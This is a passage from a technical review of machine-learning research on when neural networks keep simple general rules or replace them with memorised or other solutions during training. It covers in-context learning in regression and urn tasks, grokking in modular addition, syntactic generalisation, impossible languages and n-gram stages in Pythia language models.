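Adding tasks makes the top of the fraction larger and the bottom smaller, and the exponent is greater than one. If α were 0.5, doubling the top and halving the bottom would make the switch happen 16 times later. In the urn task, the measured switching times grew faster than the number of tasks. The last two switches did not fit the formula, apparently because the networks' movement towards memorising slowed late in training.

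Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell roughly exponentially with width, which suggests that the penalty on complexity is weaker in larger networks. If the same holds for language models, large models may end up with simple solutions less often than the networks in these experiments did, unless their more varied training text offsets this.

### Late or never

The results of Raventós and colleagues suggest that above the threshold, a network keeps the general solution permanently. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their urn task, networks kept drifting towards memorising even at high task diversity, though very slowly. In their formula, the switching time approaches infinity only as the two predictors become almost identical, when switching would barely improve predictions.

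Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence that an easy solution could last indefinitely. They trained networks on sequences from a finite set of Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the current one. They measured the time from when a network learned the general rule to when its training loss first dropped below what that rule achieves. This time appeared to grow without bound as the number of chains, M, approached about 7,000, in proportion to 1/(7,000 − M)². On that curve, going from 6,000 chains to 6,500 makes the wait four times longer. The researchers hypothesise that a network never memorises the chains when there are more than about 7,000, though no finite set of runs can prove this.

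Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, reach the opposite conclusion for the urn task, which they treat as a simple model of documents on different topics. They derive how much data each solution needs, without fitting any parameters. The general rule takes an amount that doesn't depend on the number of topics. For the memorising solution, the training tokens must well outnumber the probabilities that describe all the topics. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, there are 512 × 32, or 16,384, of these. An ideal learner's loss is then above the minimum by about

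(topics × (vocabulary size − 1)) / (2 × training tokens)

With 160,000 tokens, this is about 0.05 nats per token. One-layer transformers followed these predictions closely.

On this account, adding topics makes the general rule last longer, but the network always stops using it eventually unless something limits the network or its training. Cagnetta and Christensen searched for the best network size and training settings, whereas the regression experiments mostly compared runs of a fixed design. This difference may partly explain why Cagnetta and Christensen found no permanent threshold.

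The number of tasks may not be what matters most. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) report that the memorising predictor in linear regression is approximately ridge plus a series of corrections, which pull the estimate towards the nearest training task. They analysed kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features. These machines learn the average of the training tasks first, then something close to ridge, and finally the corrections, so ridge is an incomplete version of the memorising predictor.

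The corrections depend on how the training tasks depart from a normal distribution, and a small random set departs from it more than a large one. Turnbull and Simon tested this by training 12-layer transformers on constructed sets of 256 tasks. When they cut the difference between the set's kurtosis (roughly, how often extreme values occur) and that of a normal distribution to less than a third of its usual size, the network memorised later. When they removed the difference, the network kept the general solution for the whole run. In a version with three numbers per task, a network with fixed features learned to handle new tasks from four well-chosen training tasks, and had not memorised them after a billion samples.

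If ridge is an early part of the memorising predictor, later training adds to the function the network already computes rather than replacing it. However, the mathematics covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and it describes the network's outputs, so the internal representation could still change completely.

### Better on training tasks, worse on new ones

In all of these experiments, the solution with the lower training loss does worse on new tasks. This is not overfitting in the usual sense, because the regression networks received new inputs and new noise in every sequence and so could not have lowered their loss by storing old sequences. Cagnetta and Christensen consider the word "memorising" misleading for this reason. In their model, the network learns the topics behind the documents rather than the documents themselves, and it gets better at predicting new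 documents on those topics. What it learns would be correct if no other topics existed.

The better solution therefore depends on whether the network will face new tasks, and the training loss contains no information about that. A general concept might be very useful outside the training data, but that does not stop training from replacing it with a narrower alternative that predicts the training text better. In the runs where ridge was temporary, the network did best on new tasks well before it reached its lowest training loss.

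### In-context learning that fades

A similar change can happen even when both solutions always give the right answer. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt had eight labelled characters, then one for the network to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label of a matching character in the prompt or recall the label from training. To find out which it was doing, the researchers tested it on prompts with randomly assigned labels, where only copying would work.

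A 12-layer transformer first learned to copy, then gradually lost the ability while its training loss continued to fall. Most of these runs lasted 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before the ability peaked.

Singh and colleagues conjecture that copying fades, even though it works, because it leaves a slightly higher loss than remembering. They suggest the loss is higher because attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to find the matching character, never matches perfectly.

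The ability faded more slowly when there were more kinds of character. It also appeared later and faded more slowly when some kinds were moderately more common than others, as words are in natural language. Weight decay seemed to prevent the fading for as long as the runs lasted, but extra layers gave no consistent benefit. The researchers did not test large language models, but they think the enormous variety of language, and its mix of common and rare words, may explain why nobody had reported such a loss in those models.

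In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the change inside a two-layer network. In its final strategy, the network remembered which label belonged to a character, but it could use that memory only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt. This strategy and copying used the same second layer, and the switch between them took place in the first. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, the behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the very start.

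The shared layer also explains how copying, the temporary strategy, got started. A new network learned very slowly on data that only copying could solve, but it learned to copy quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from the finished network. So learning the strategy that eventually replaced copying had first helped copying to form, because both needed that layer. If the later strategy was already fully formed, however, copying never appeared.

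Finally, they tried to remove the disadvantage of copying by making the match easier to find. In the original data, the matching character in the prompt was usually a different drawing of the same character. They replaced it with the identical image. Copying then lasted until the end of training in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one. It was the faster strategy to learn in either case, and it seems to have faded on the original data because its loss was slightly higher.

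## Experiments in which two rules fit the data equally well

When two solutions have the same loss, inductive bias determines which one the model learns. Researchers have created such cases in arithmetic and grammar, where they can also check whether the learned rule is compact and whether people use it.

### From a look-up table to a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 11 + 3 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with 113 counting as 0. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay.

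The model soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs, as a look-up table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to almost 100%. This delayed improvement is an example of grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the general rule from the network's weights:

1. The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number.
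2. It combines the positions of a and b using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the position of a + b. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the start.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is right.
4. It adds up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

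One circle would barely separate the right answer from the best wrong one, which scores 99.8% as high. But numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on the others, so only the right answer scores highly on all five. This is a Fourier method, which breaks the problem into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these five frequencies from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%.

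They also measured the strength of this circuit throughout training. The network memorised its training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 passes, the Fourier circuit grew steadily, with no visible effect on the loss for unseen pairs. The network then lost its memorised answers, and only then started to do well on new pairs. So gradient descent gradually replaced an early solution that already got every training example right.

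### Why the circuit with less weight wins

A network that gets every training pair right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights down. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the balance between these two pressures favours the more efficient circuit, which reaches a given level of confidence with smaller weights.

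Suppose, using invented figures, that either circuit can score the right answer 10 points above each of the 112 alternatives, on the logarithmic scale that networks use. The prediction loss is about 0.005 nats for either circuit. If the look-up table needs squared weights totalling 200 and the Fourier circuit needs 100, a penalty of 0.0005 times that total is 0.10 for the look-up table and 0.05 for the Fourier circuit. The difference is ten times the remaining prediction loss. The network still learns the look-up table first because it can learn it faster. Once the Fourier circuit has begun to form, shifting weight to it lowers the sum of the prediction loss and the penalty.

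The look-up table becomes less efficient as the training data grows, because each new pair requires more weight to store, while the Fourier circuit handles any number of pairs with the same weights. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by measuring networks that contained only one of the two circuits. Above some critical number of training pairs, training should therefore favour the Fourier circuit. More data favours the compact solution here, whereas in the crossover formula it favours the complex one. The formula assumes that the complex solution predicts better and has a fixed length, but this look-up table predicts no better and gets longer with every example.

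This led Varma and colleagues to predict that a network could also switch back from the general rule to memorising, which they called ungrokking. They trained networks on the full dataset until they had learned the general rule, then continued training on a small part of the same data. When that part contained few enough pairs, accuracy on the pairs left out fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The number of pairs below which this happened was the same whether weight decay was weak or strong, as the theory predicts. The general rule still gave the right answer for every pair in the smaller set, but the networks abandoned it because memorising so few pairs took smaller weights.

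Of 200 runs with slightly more data than the threshold, at least six finished with only middling accuracy on new pairs, apparently because both circuits remained.

Varma and colleagues think efficiency may also explain why weight decay preserved copying in the transformers that Singh and colleagues trained. The biggest gap in the theory is that other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, although it is slower. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient solutions, but less strongly than weight decay does. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, did not grok without some form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay).

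### Compact, but not how people add

The winning circuit is simple in the sense that it needs little weight, but it resembles human arithmetic only loosely. It arranges numbers on a circle, as a clock face does, but it uses five circles with the numbers in five different orders and multiplies cosines, which nobody does to work out 11 + 3.

Another network may use a different circuit. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 59. They discovered a method they call the Pizza, an alternative to the one Nanda and colleagues found, which they call the Clock.

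The Pizza method finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 11 and 1 lies on the vertical line through the centre, and so do the midpoints between 10 and 2 and between 8 and 4. All these pairs add to 12. The midpoints of pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, so the network can read the answer off the line. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre. The networks compensated by using several circles. In one network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%.

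Which method a network learned depended on details of its architecture. The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which the network's other layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the normal attention mechanism each network kept. Networks with more attention tended to learn the Clock and those with less tended to learn the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock.

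Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along a line or a looping curve. These percentages include many networks with artificially weakened attention, so they do not show how common circles are in ordinary transformers. All the networks counted answered every held-out pair correctly, so their accuracy could not be used to tell which method they used.

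*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies a network uses to a kind of lottery among its random starting weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm. If so, networks may be similar in a way that is hard to see in their weights, but that similarity would not make the algorithm any more like a person's.

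### Word order or sentence structure

Grammar offers a tie in which one of the rules is clearly the human one. To turn "the dog does chase the cats that do sleep" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. This fits two rules:

- **Word order:** move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence ("does", "do", "can" and so on).
- **Sentence structure:** move the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause.

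The two rules turn "the dog that doesn't bark does sleep" into different questions. The structure rule gives "does the dog that doesn't bark sleep?", while the word-order rule gives "doesn't the dog that bark does sleep?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the rules but learn the structure rule anyway, so they must have an innate bias towards it.

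In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) tested whether networks have such a bias. They trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers. They trained each design 100 times from different random starts. Most designs preferred the word-order rule, and two preferred the structure rule. But on a similar task, which was to put past-tense sentences into the present, every design that read words in sequence made the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject.

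Only networks built in the shape of each sentence's correct grammatical tree followed the structure rule on both tasks, with typical scores of 99% and 94%. When McCoy and colleagues gave them the wrong trees, the scores fell to 5% and 7%. In one design, the share of test questions that followed the structure rule ranged from 17% to 90%, depending only on chance differences in the starting weights and the order of the examples.

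Early results for transformers were no better, as the title *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) suggests. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. They trained transformers for 300,000 steps, long after accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had stopped improving. Average accuracy on the decisive sentences reached 80%, compared with below 20% in earlier work, and several runs were nearly perfect. Networks of medium depth did best, while very shallow and very deep ones mostly failed. Yet even the networks that failed processed sentences internally in a way that roughly matched the correct grammatical trees, so a human-like internal structure did not guarantee that a network would apply the human rule.

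### Why the structure rule can win

Longer training led networks away from the word-order rule, even though that rule seems simpler. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced this to the training objective. They compared five objectives on five grammar tasks, with five runs each. Only language modelling, where the network predicts every token including those in the original sentence, consistently led to the structure rule. Even then, the average score on English questions was about 75%, because some runs reached 100% and others fell short. Recurrent networks trained this way also switched to the structure rule on the question task. McCoy and colleagues had trained theirs only to produce the output sentence, which may partly explain their results.

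Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the structure rule is simpler for a network that has to predict whole sentences. They tested this with a task in which a verb has to agree with its subject, using hand-written grammars and a calculation much like the description-length formula. For a training set with 120 types of sentence, the lengths in nats were as follows.

| Grammar | Length of the grammar | Length of the data given the grammar | Total |
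|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 367 | 639 | 1,006 |
| Word order | 619 | 616 | 1,235 |
| List of all 120 types | 4,567 | 574 | 5,141 |
| Any kind of word in any order | 58 | 2,297 | 2,355 |

The structure grammar had the lowest total, and transformers trained on this data followed the structure rule. When the data contained only 12 types of sentence, the any-order grammar had the lowest total, and the transformers preferred neither rule.

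The result depends on counting each type of sentence once, although the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences. If every sentence were counted, the fit to the data would matter about 400 times as much, and the list of 120 types would have the lowest total by far. The transformers did not behave as if they had learned such a list. So either they were much more strongly biased towards simplicity than the formula implies, or the formula describes what they were doing poorly. Two datasets are also very few for establishing a correlation.

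Networks that came to favour the structure rule still contained the word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues searched for smaller networks inside the full one by switching off some of its attention heads, the units that move information between words. After 15,000 steps of training on questions, a full network followed the structure rule 30% of the time, while one subset of its heads followed it 100% of the time and another 0%. Both kinds of subset remained until the end of training, even as the full network came to favour structure.

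### Which sentences decide

The question-formation data also included sentences that the network only had to copy. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) showed in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that these copied sentences determine which rule the network learns. They focused on centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main one, as in "the dog that chased the cats is asleep". To predict "is" here, a network has to make the verb agree with "dog" rather than the nearer noun "cats".

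They trained 50 transformers on each mixture of data. When the copying examples included no centre-embedded sentences, none of the 50 learned the structure rule. When all the copying examples were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it. In both cases the networks got every familiar question right. The two rules predict the questions equally well, but keeping track of structure helps to predict the other sentences, and the networks extended it to questions.

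The outcome was unpredictable when one copying example in ten lacked a centre-embedded clause. Some runs ended with the structure rule, some with the word-order rule, and others switched between them until training stopped. The runs that settled on a rule scored either 100% or 0% on the sentences that distinguish the two rules, although their training losses looked the same throughout.

The variety of sentence structures in the copying data also mattered. With fewer than five different structures, networks applied the structure rule only to structures they had seen. With between 5 and 20, their behaviour was unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably learned the general rule. When almost all the copying examples favoured word order, variety led networks to settle on the word-order rule instead. Variety therefore led to a general rule, and the content of the sentences determined whether it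 was the one humans use.

### Languages that people could not learn

We can also look for a human-like bias by comparing how quickly a network learns different languages. Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn languages impossible for humans as well as they learn real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission* by altering a collection of English text according to set rules. Here is how some of those rules would change "the dog sleeps by the old door".

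| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | a new random order for every sentence | by door the sleeps old dog the |
| Fixed shuffle | one arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | old the by dog door sleeps the |
| Local shuffle | the same reordering within each group of three | sleeps the dog old by the door |
| Even-odd | every other word, then the rest | the sleeps the door dog by old |
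| Partial reversal | reverse everything after a marker, R | the dog sleeps R door old the by |
| Hop | put the verb's singular marker, S, four words later | the dog sleep by the old door S |

The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, from scratch five times on each language. They tracked perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20. The learning curves separated after about 500 steps. Random shuffles had the highest perplexity, followed by fixed shuffles, and the models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. In a closer test of the Hop languages, models trained with the marker right after the verb assigned lower probability to misplaced markers than models trained on languages where placing the marker required counting words.

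The random shuffle is weak evidence of a bias, because shuffling a ten-token sentence can add up to 15 nats of unpredictability that no learner could remove. The other changes are reversible, so a perfect predictor would have the same total loss on a sentence before and after them, and any difference comes from the learner. The fixed shuffles therefore show that GPT-2 has a bias, though possibly only towards text in which words that help predict each other are close together, as they tend to be in human languages.

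*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) applied the method to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, with six alterations of each. GPT-2 usually learned the altered version as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily. Perplexity differed much more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions. Some of the alterations were mild, such as swapping neighbouring words, and the reported computing time suggests only one run per condition. *Anything Goes?* (2025) also compared several languages and found that learning behaviour did not separate all the real ones from all the impossible ones.

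*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) accepts much of the original data but disputes its interpretation. It points out that models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English, and argues that the hard ones were just more complex or random. That seems right about the random shuffle. The argument is compatible with a general preference for simple patterns, but it counts against a preference for specifically human ones. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) more hopefully suggests that researchers could modify the architecture until models do separate possible from impossible languages, for example by limiting how well they handle distant words. The preference would then come from the new design rather than from next-token training alone.

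*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a newer experiment with GPT-2 small, found much larger differences. The final loss was 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 with an artificial negation rule and 1.81 on reversed text, each from a single run. The gap of nearly 1 nat for reversed text is hard to reconcile with the results of Ziv and colleagues, who also tested full reversal. Until someone explains the discrepancy, this experiment adds little to the case for a human-like bias.

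### From small tasks to large models

These small experiments show that separate training runs can learn different rules when two rules fit the data equally well, but not how often this happens in a large language model, which learns thousands of skills at once. Varma and colleagues expect circuits in realistic models to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, without the clear gap between two solutions that makes grokking sudden.

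Exact ties are also probably rarer in ordinary text. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the structure rule to a training set of 100,000. The networks quickly learned the structure rule, and the researchers could no longer find a part of them that followed word order. A large collection of text is likely to contain many such sentences, so the structure rule, which is the human one, would give a lower loss there. Ties are more likely to persist where the text almost never contains examples that distinguish the rules.

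But more realistic text doesn't always favour the human rule. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) used speech addressed to children instead of artificial sentences. Training on next-word prediction before question formation made recurrent networks slightly more likely to follow sentence structure, but transformers less likely. The choice of rule also varied considerably with the particular auxiliary verbs in the sentence, which neither rule predicts.

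## The order in which language models learn

The experiments so far mostly used small networks and artificial data. To study models trained on ordinary text, researchers can examine checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Much of this work uses the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a large public collection of text called the Pile. They range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each training step used about two million tokens. Checkpoints show what a model learns first and whether it retains what it learned, but they can't show which other solutions training might have found.

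### Word counts first

The crudest way to predict the next word is to count words. Unigram statistics record how common each word is. Bigram statistics record how often each word follows a given word, and trigram statistics how often it follows a given pair of words. After "she sat on the", a unigram predictor gives "chair" the same small probability as anywhere else. A bigram predictor uses how often "chair" follows "the", and a trigram predictor uses how often it follows "on the". These are all n-gram statistics, where an n-gram is a run of n words or tokens.

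Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested when during training the Pythia models predict text from the frequencies of tokens and token pairs. They counted both in the Pile, then generated artificial text that matched those counts and had no other structure. In the bigram version, each pair of neighbouring tokens is ordinary but the whole is nonsense, something like "he said that the end of his own car is not". Bigram counts give the best possible predictions for this text. A model that also relies on longer context will do worse, because that context is misleading here.

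The models' loss on both kinds of artificial text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, less than 0.2% of the way through training, and did so first on the unigram text. It then rose until about step 1,024. So the models' predictions were at first close to those based on word counts, but soon became less so. Later the loss fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer the statistics of an unfamiliar text from the text itself. The largest model's predictions on the bigram text improved over the course of a sequence only in checkpoints after step 8,000.

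The unigram solution, which the models learned first, was a very poor one. On the Pile, the best unigram predictor has a loss of 2.89 bits per byte of text, and the best bigram predictor has a loss of 2.04. The difference is about 0.59 nats per byte. Even for a one-byte token, that would be more than 50 times the 0.011-nat gain in the "Paris" example, and most tokens are several bytes long. The n-gram stages therefore show that training quickly replaces an easy solution when the model can learn a much better one, but they provide little evidence about marginal gains.

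N-gram statistics are simple in the sense that they use little context and models learn them early, but they take a lot of space to describe. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full table of bigrams has 2.5 billion entries, whereas some rules of grammar fit in a sentence.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same order on real sentences. They collected 1,418 checkpoints from Pythia and several other model families, and recorded the probability each gave to more than 110,000 words in sentences that were not in the training data. They compared these with the words' n-gram probabilities, for n from one to five. The match with unigrams peaked first, then bigrams, and so on. As the models came to match longer n-grams, they matched the shorter ones less well, and this decline was largest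 in the larger models. The order was the same in Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers, although Michaelov and colleagues trained only small versions of these, and only briefly.

They also used regressions to predict the models' probabilities from three quantities: how common a word is, its 5-gram probability, and how close it is in meaning to the words before it. Psychologists use similar regressions to study how people anticipate words. When the models matched unigrams most closely, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. That figure then dropped sharply, but after the first few dozen training steps it never fell below half, even in the largest models.

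Word counts are informative, so any good predictor will often agree with them, and this agreement does not mean that word counts make up half of the finished models. Better evidence that the early solution left a trace is that the models kept giving common words more probability than their 5-gram statistics would suggest. Michaelov and colleagues also cite evidence that the parts of a transformer that compute bigram statistics last throughout training, though they become less effective and less distinct.

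Belrose and colleagues speculate that larger models have room to keep their early n-gram features, while smaller ones partly overwrite them. This may be compatible with the finding that larger models move further from short n-grams. A large model could keep the ability to predict from bigrams and use it on text that has no other structure, while relying on better cues in ordinary sentences.

### Attention that follows grammar

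In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether learning an easy solution early keeps a model from learning a better one. They trained versions of BERT, a 12-layer transformer, on books and Wikipedia. BERT is a masked language model, so it fills in blanks using the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token.

Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical links. In "builds ugly nests", one head might connect "ugly" to the noun it describes and another might connect "nests" to its verb. To measure this, Chen and colleagues took the best head for each kind of link and checked how often it gave the most attention to the grammatically correct word.

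This score jumped at about the same point in all three runs, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. It then levelled off while the loss continued to fall. Shortly afterwards, with this internal structure already in place, the models improved on a grammar test in which they had to prefer sentences like "these patients do respect themselves" to "these patients do respect himself".

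To test whether the ability depends on the structure, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. Separately, they tried applying the penalty only at the start of training. The table shows results averaged over three runs per condition, with the ordinary fill-in-the-blank loss in nats.

| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score at 300,000 steps |
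|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 75% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 76% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 62% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 77% |

If grammatical attention keeps a model from learning something better, temporarily suppressing it should lower the loss. Suppression lowered the loss by 0.02 nats at 100,000 steps, but the advantage had gone by 300,000 steps. The early gain may also be slightly overstated, because Chen and colleagues tried several lengths of suppression and chose 3,000 steps, the length that gave the lowest loss at step 100,000. This evidence suggests that grammatical attention slowed the models' learning slightly but did not stop them from reaching an equally low loss.

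Longer suppression had a very different effect. At around step 6,000, the penalised models' loss dropped as they learned an alternative strategy, which seems to have relied more on which words occurred anywhere in the passage and less on the words nearby. If the researchers removed the penalty after this point, grammatical attention never rose sharply as it usually does, and the models ended up with a higher loss than normal ones. Removing the penalty while the models were switching to the alternative strategy gave the worst results.

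Here an early solution kept the models from learning a better and more human-like one, in which attention follows the links that grammarians draw between words. This happened only after the researchers intervened. In ordinary training, the models developed grammatical attention every time.

Suppression during only the first 1% of training still changed which words the finished model got right, but not how many. Late in training, the briefly penalised models had the same average loss as normal models, but their predictions differed from those of normal models by more than normal models differed from each other. Their internal activity differed from that of normal models only about as much as normal models differ from each other.

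Chen and colleagues also conclude, more boldly, that human accounts of language are so simple that a model which adopts something like them early may be at a disadvantage. The result at 300,000 steps does little to support this. The runs with a permanent reward had a much higher loss, but that could be because the reward forced the models to pay attention to grammatical neighbours even where doing so didn't help.

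### Repeating the hard examples

Changing the training data can also weaken the bias towards easy solutions. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) begin with a simplified transformer that, like Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks, learns the strongest pattern first and the rest one at a time. They prove that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that steers the model towards flatter solutions, spreads early training time more evenly across the patterns. But the version that works for language models took more than six times as long as ordinary training and used twice the memory, so they looked for a way to get a similar effect with less time and memory.

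Their method has three steps:

1. Train a very small model, with 70 million parameters, on the data for a third of a pass, and record its loss on every example at five checkpoints.
2. Sort the examples into two groups, those whose loss falls early and those whose loss stays high.
3. Train the larger model on the same data with extra copies of the hard group.

The researchers fine-tuned four models that other developers had pretrained, using about 262,000 maths problems with answers. Of these problems, 38% were hard for the small model. Repeating the hard examples raised all four models' average accuracy on six maths tests.

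| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With hard examples repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Phi-2 | 56.5% | 58.0% |

The headline figure of 18% comes from Gemma's gain, measured relative to its starting accuracy. Some scores fell, such as Phi-2's on one test, which dropped from 60.2% to 58.0%.

Extra training alone does not explain the improvement. When Gangavarapu and colleagues repeated the same number of random examples instead of hard ones, average accuracy hardly changed for the two models they tested, and repeating easy examples lowered it. They also had a language model write new versions of the hard problems. These helped less than copies, perhaps because only about half of them were hard. Using copies and new versions together worked best.

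These results fit the idea that easy patterns take up too much of training, but there is also a more ordinary explanation. Copying the hard examples makes each one count more than once in the loss, so the models may simply have improved at what they were trained to do more of. The experiment also covers only fine-tuning and measures accuracy on tests, so it doesn't establish that learning something easier first keeps a model from reaching a lower next-token loss in pretraining.

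### Do early features survive?

A model's predictions show only part of what it has learned at each stage of training. To track its internal features, researchers use a crosscoder, a tool that describes many checkpoints with one shared list of features. Because the list is the same for every checkpoint, researchers can see when each feature strengthens or fades.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied this to the readout, the final comparison between the context vector and the token vectors. A feature here is a direction that the vectors of a group of tokens share. The researchers followed the features across 32 checkpoints in each of four models. What happened to them varied a great deal:

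- In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. Others lasted, and some emerged late.
- In Pythia-6.9B, nearly all the features lasted.
- In OLMo-2-7B, a model from another developer, most features emerged late.

The 24% comes almost entirely from checkpoints before step 256. When He and colleagues left those out, the share of readout features in Pythia-1B that grew early and then decayed dropped to 0.02%. They suggest that the features that faded may belong to the stage when the model predicts from word frequency. Some could also be remnants of the random starting values.

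This suggests that early representations survive, but the shares change with the crosscoder's settings, such as how many features it may use. A feature that lasts can also change, because both its direction and the set of tokens that share it may shift during training.

The readout learns some recognisably human distinctions early. He and colleagues took 35 broad categories, such as words for animals, from WordNet, a dictionary that linguists organised by meaning. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a token's vector whether it belonged to a category. In Pythia-160M, typical accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 87% by the end of training. Most categories made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000, within the first 1% of training.

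The readout covers only the final step of the calculation. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) examines the activity inside Pythia-1B, where the turnover appears greater. Features that respond to low-level details of the text, or that people can't interpret, fade, while features that detect points of grammar emerge and grow stronger up to 286 billion tokens of training. We would expect the reverse if better prediction led away from human concepts at this scale. However, a model with a billion parameters is weak by current standards, and Olah's curve also predicts this pattern for models still approaching human ability.

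The work on the readout also suggests that during the n-gram stages, when a model's predictions look like word counts, the model may already contain the beginnings of grammar. By step 512, a classifier could tell almost perfectly from the internal activity of Pythia-6.9B whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural. But the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance, because the readout could not yet use this information.

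He and colleagues changed this timing by varying how fast the readout learned in small models with 31 million parameters. A sixteenfold increase in the readout's learning rate moved the typical peak of its features from step 128 to step 32, and the models' predictions caught up sooner with what their internal activity contained. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other, which He and colleagues count as little effect. That difference is small compared with the early gap of about 2 nats, but it is several times larger than the gains that matter for the question of slightly better predictors. With only one run for each setting, it could be due to chance.

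### Do separate runs agree?

If training were highly path dependent, runs that start from different weights and see the text in a different order should diverge. The PolyPythias, by van der Wal and colleagues, make it possible to test this by adding nine Pythia runs with different random seeds at each of several sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters.

In Michaelov and colleagues' analysis, runs of the same size went through the n-gram stages at almost the same time, and small differences in the first ten steps soon disappeared. Belrose and colleagues likewise found that the seed had very little effect on the loss curves for their artificial text. However, one of the GPT-2-style models that Michaelov and colleagues examined stayed close to the other runs of its size until late in training, when a single checkpoint, at step 256,000, departed sharply from the pattern.

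Models with different designs also made similar predictions. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93. The researchers suggest that next-token prediction itself, more than the design or the data, may determine the stages that models go through.

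This evidence is convincing for the broad stages but less so for finer details, because a correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variation unexplained, and rare constructions hardly affect an average over 110,000 words. If two Pythia runs had learned opposite grammar rules, as some of Qin and colleagues' small networks did, these figures would not show it.

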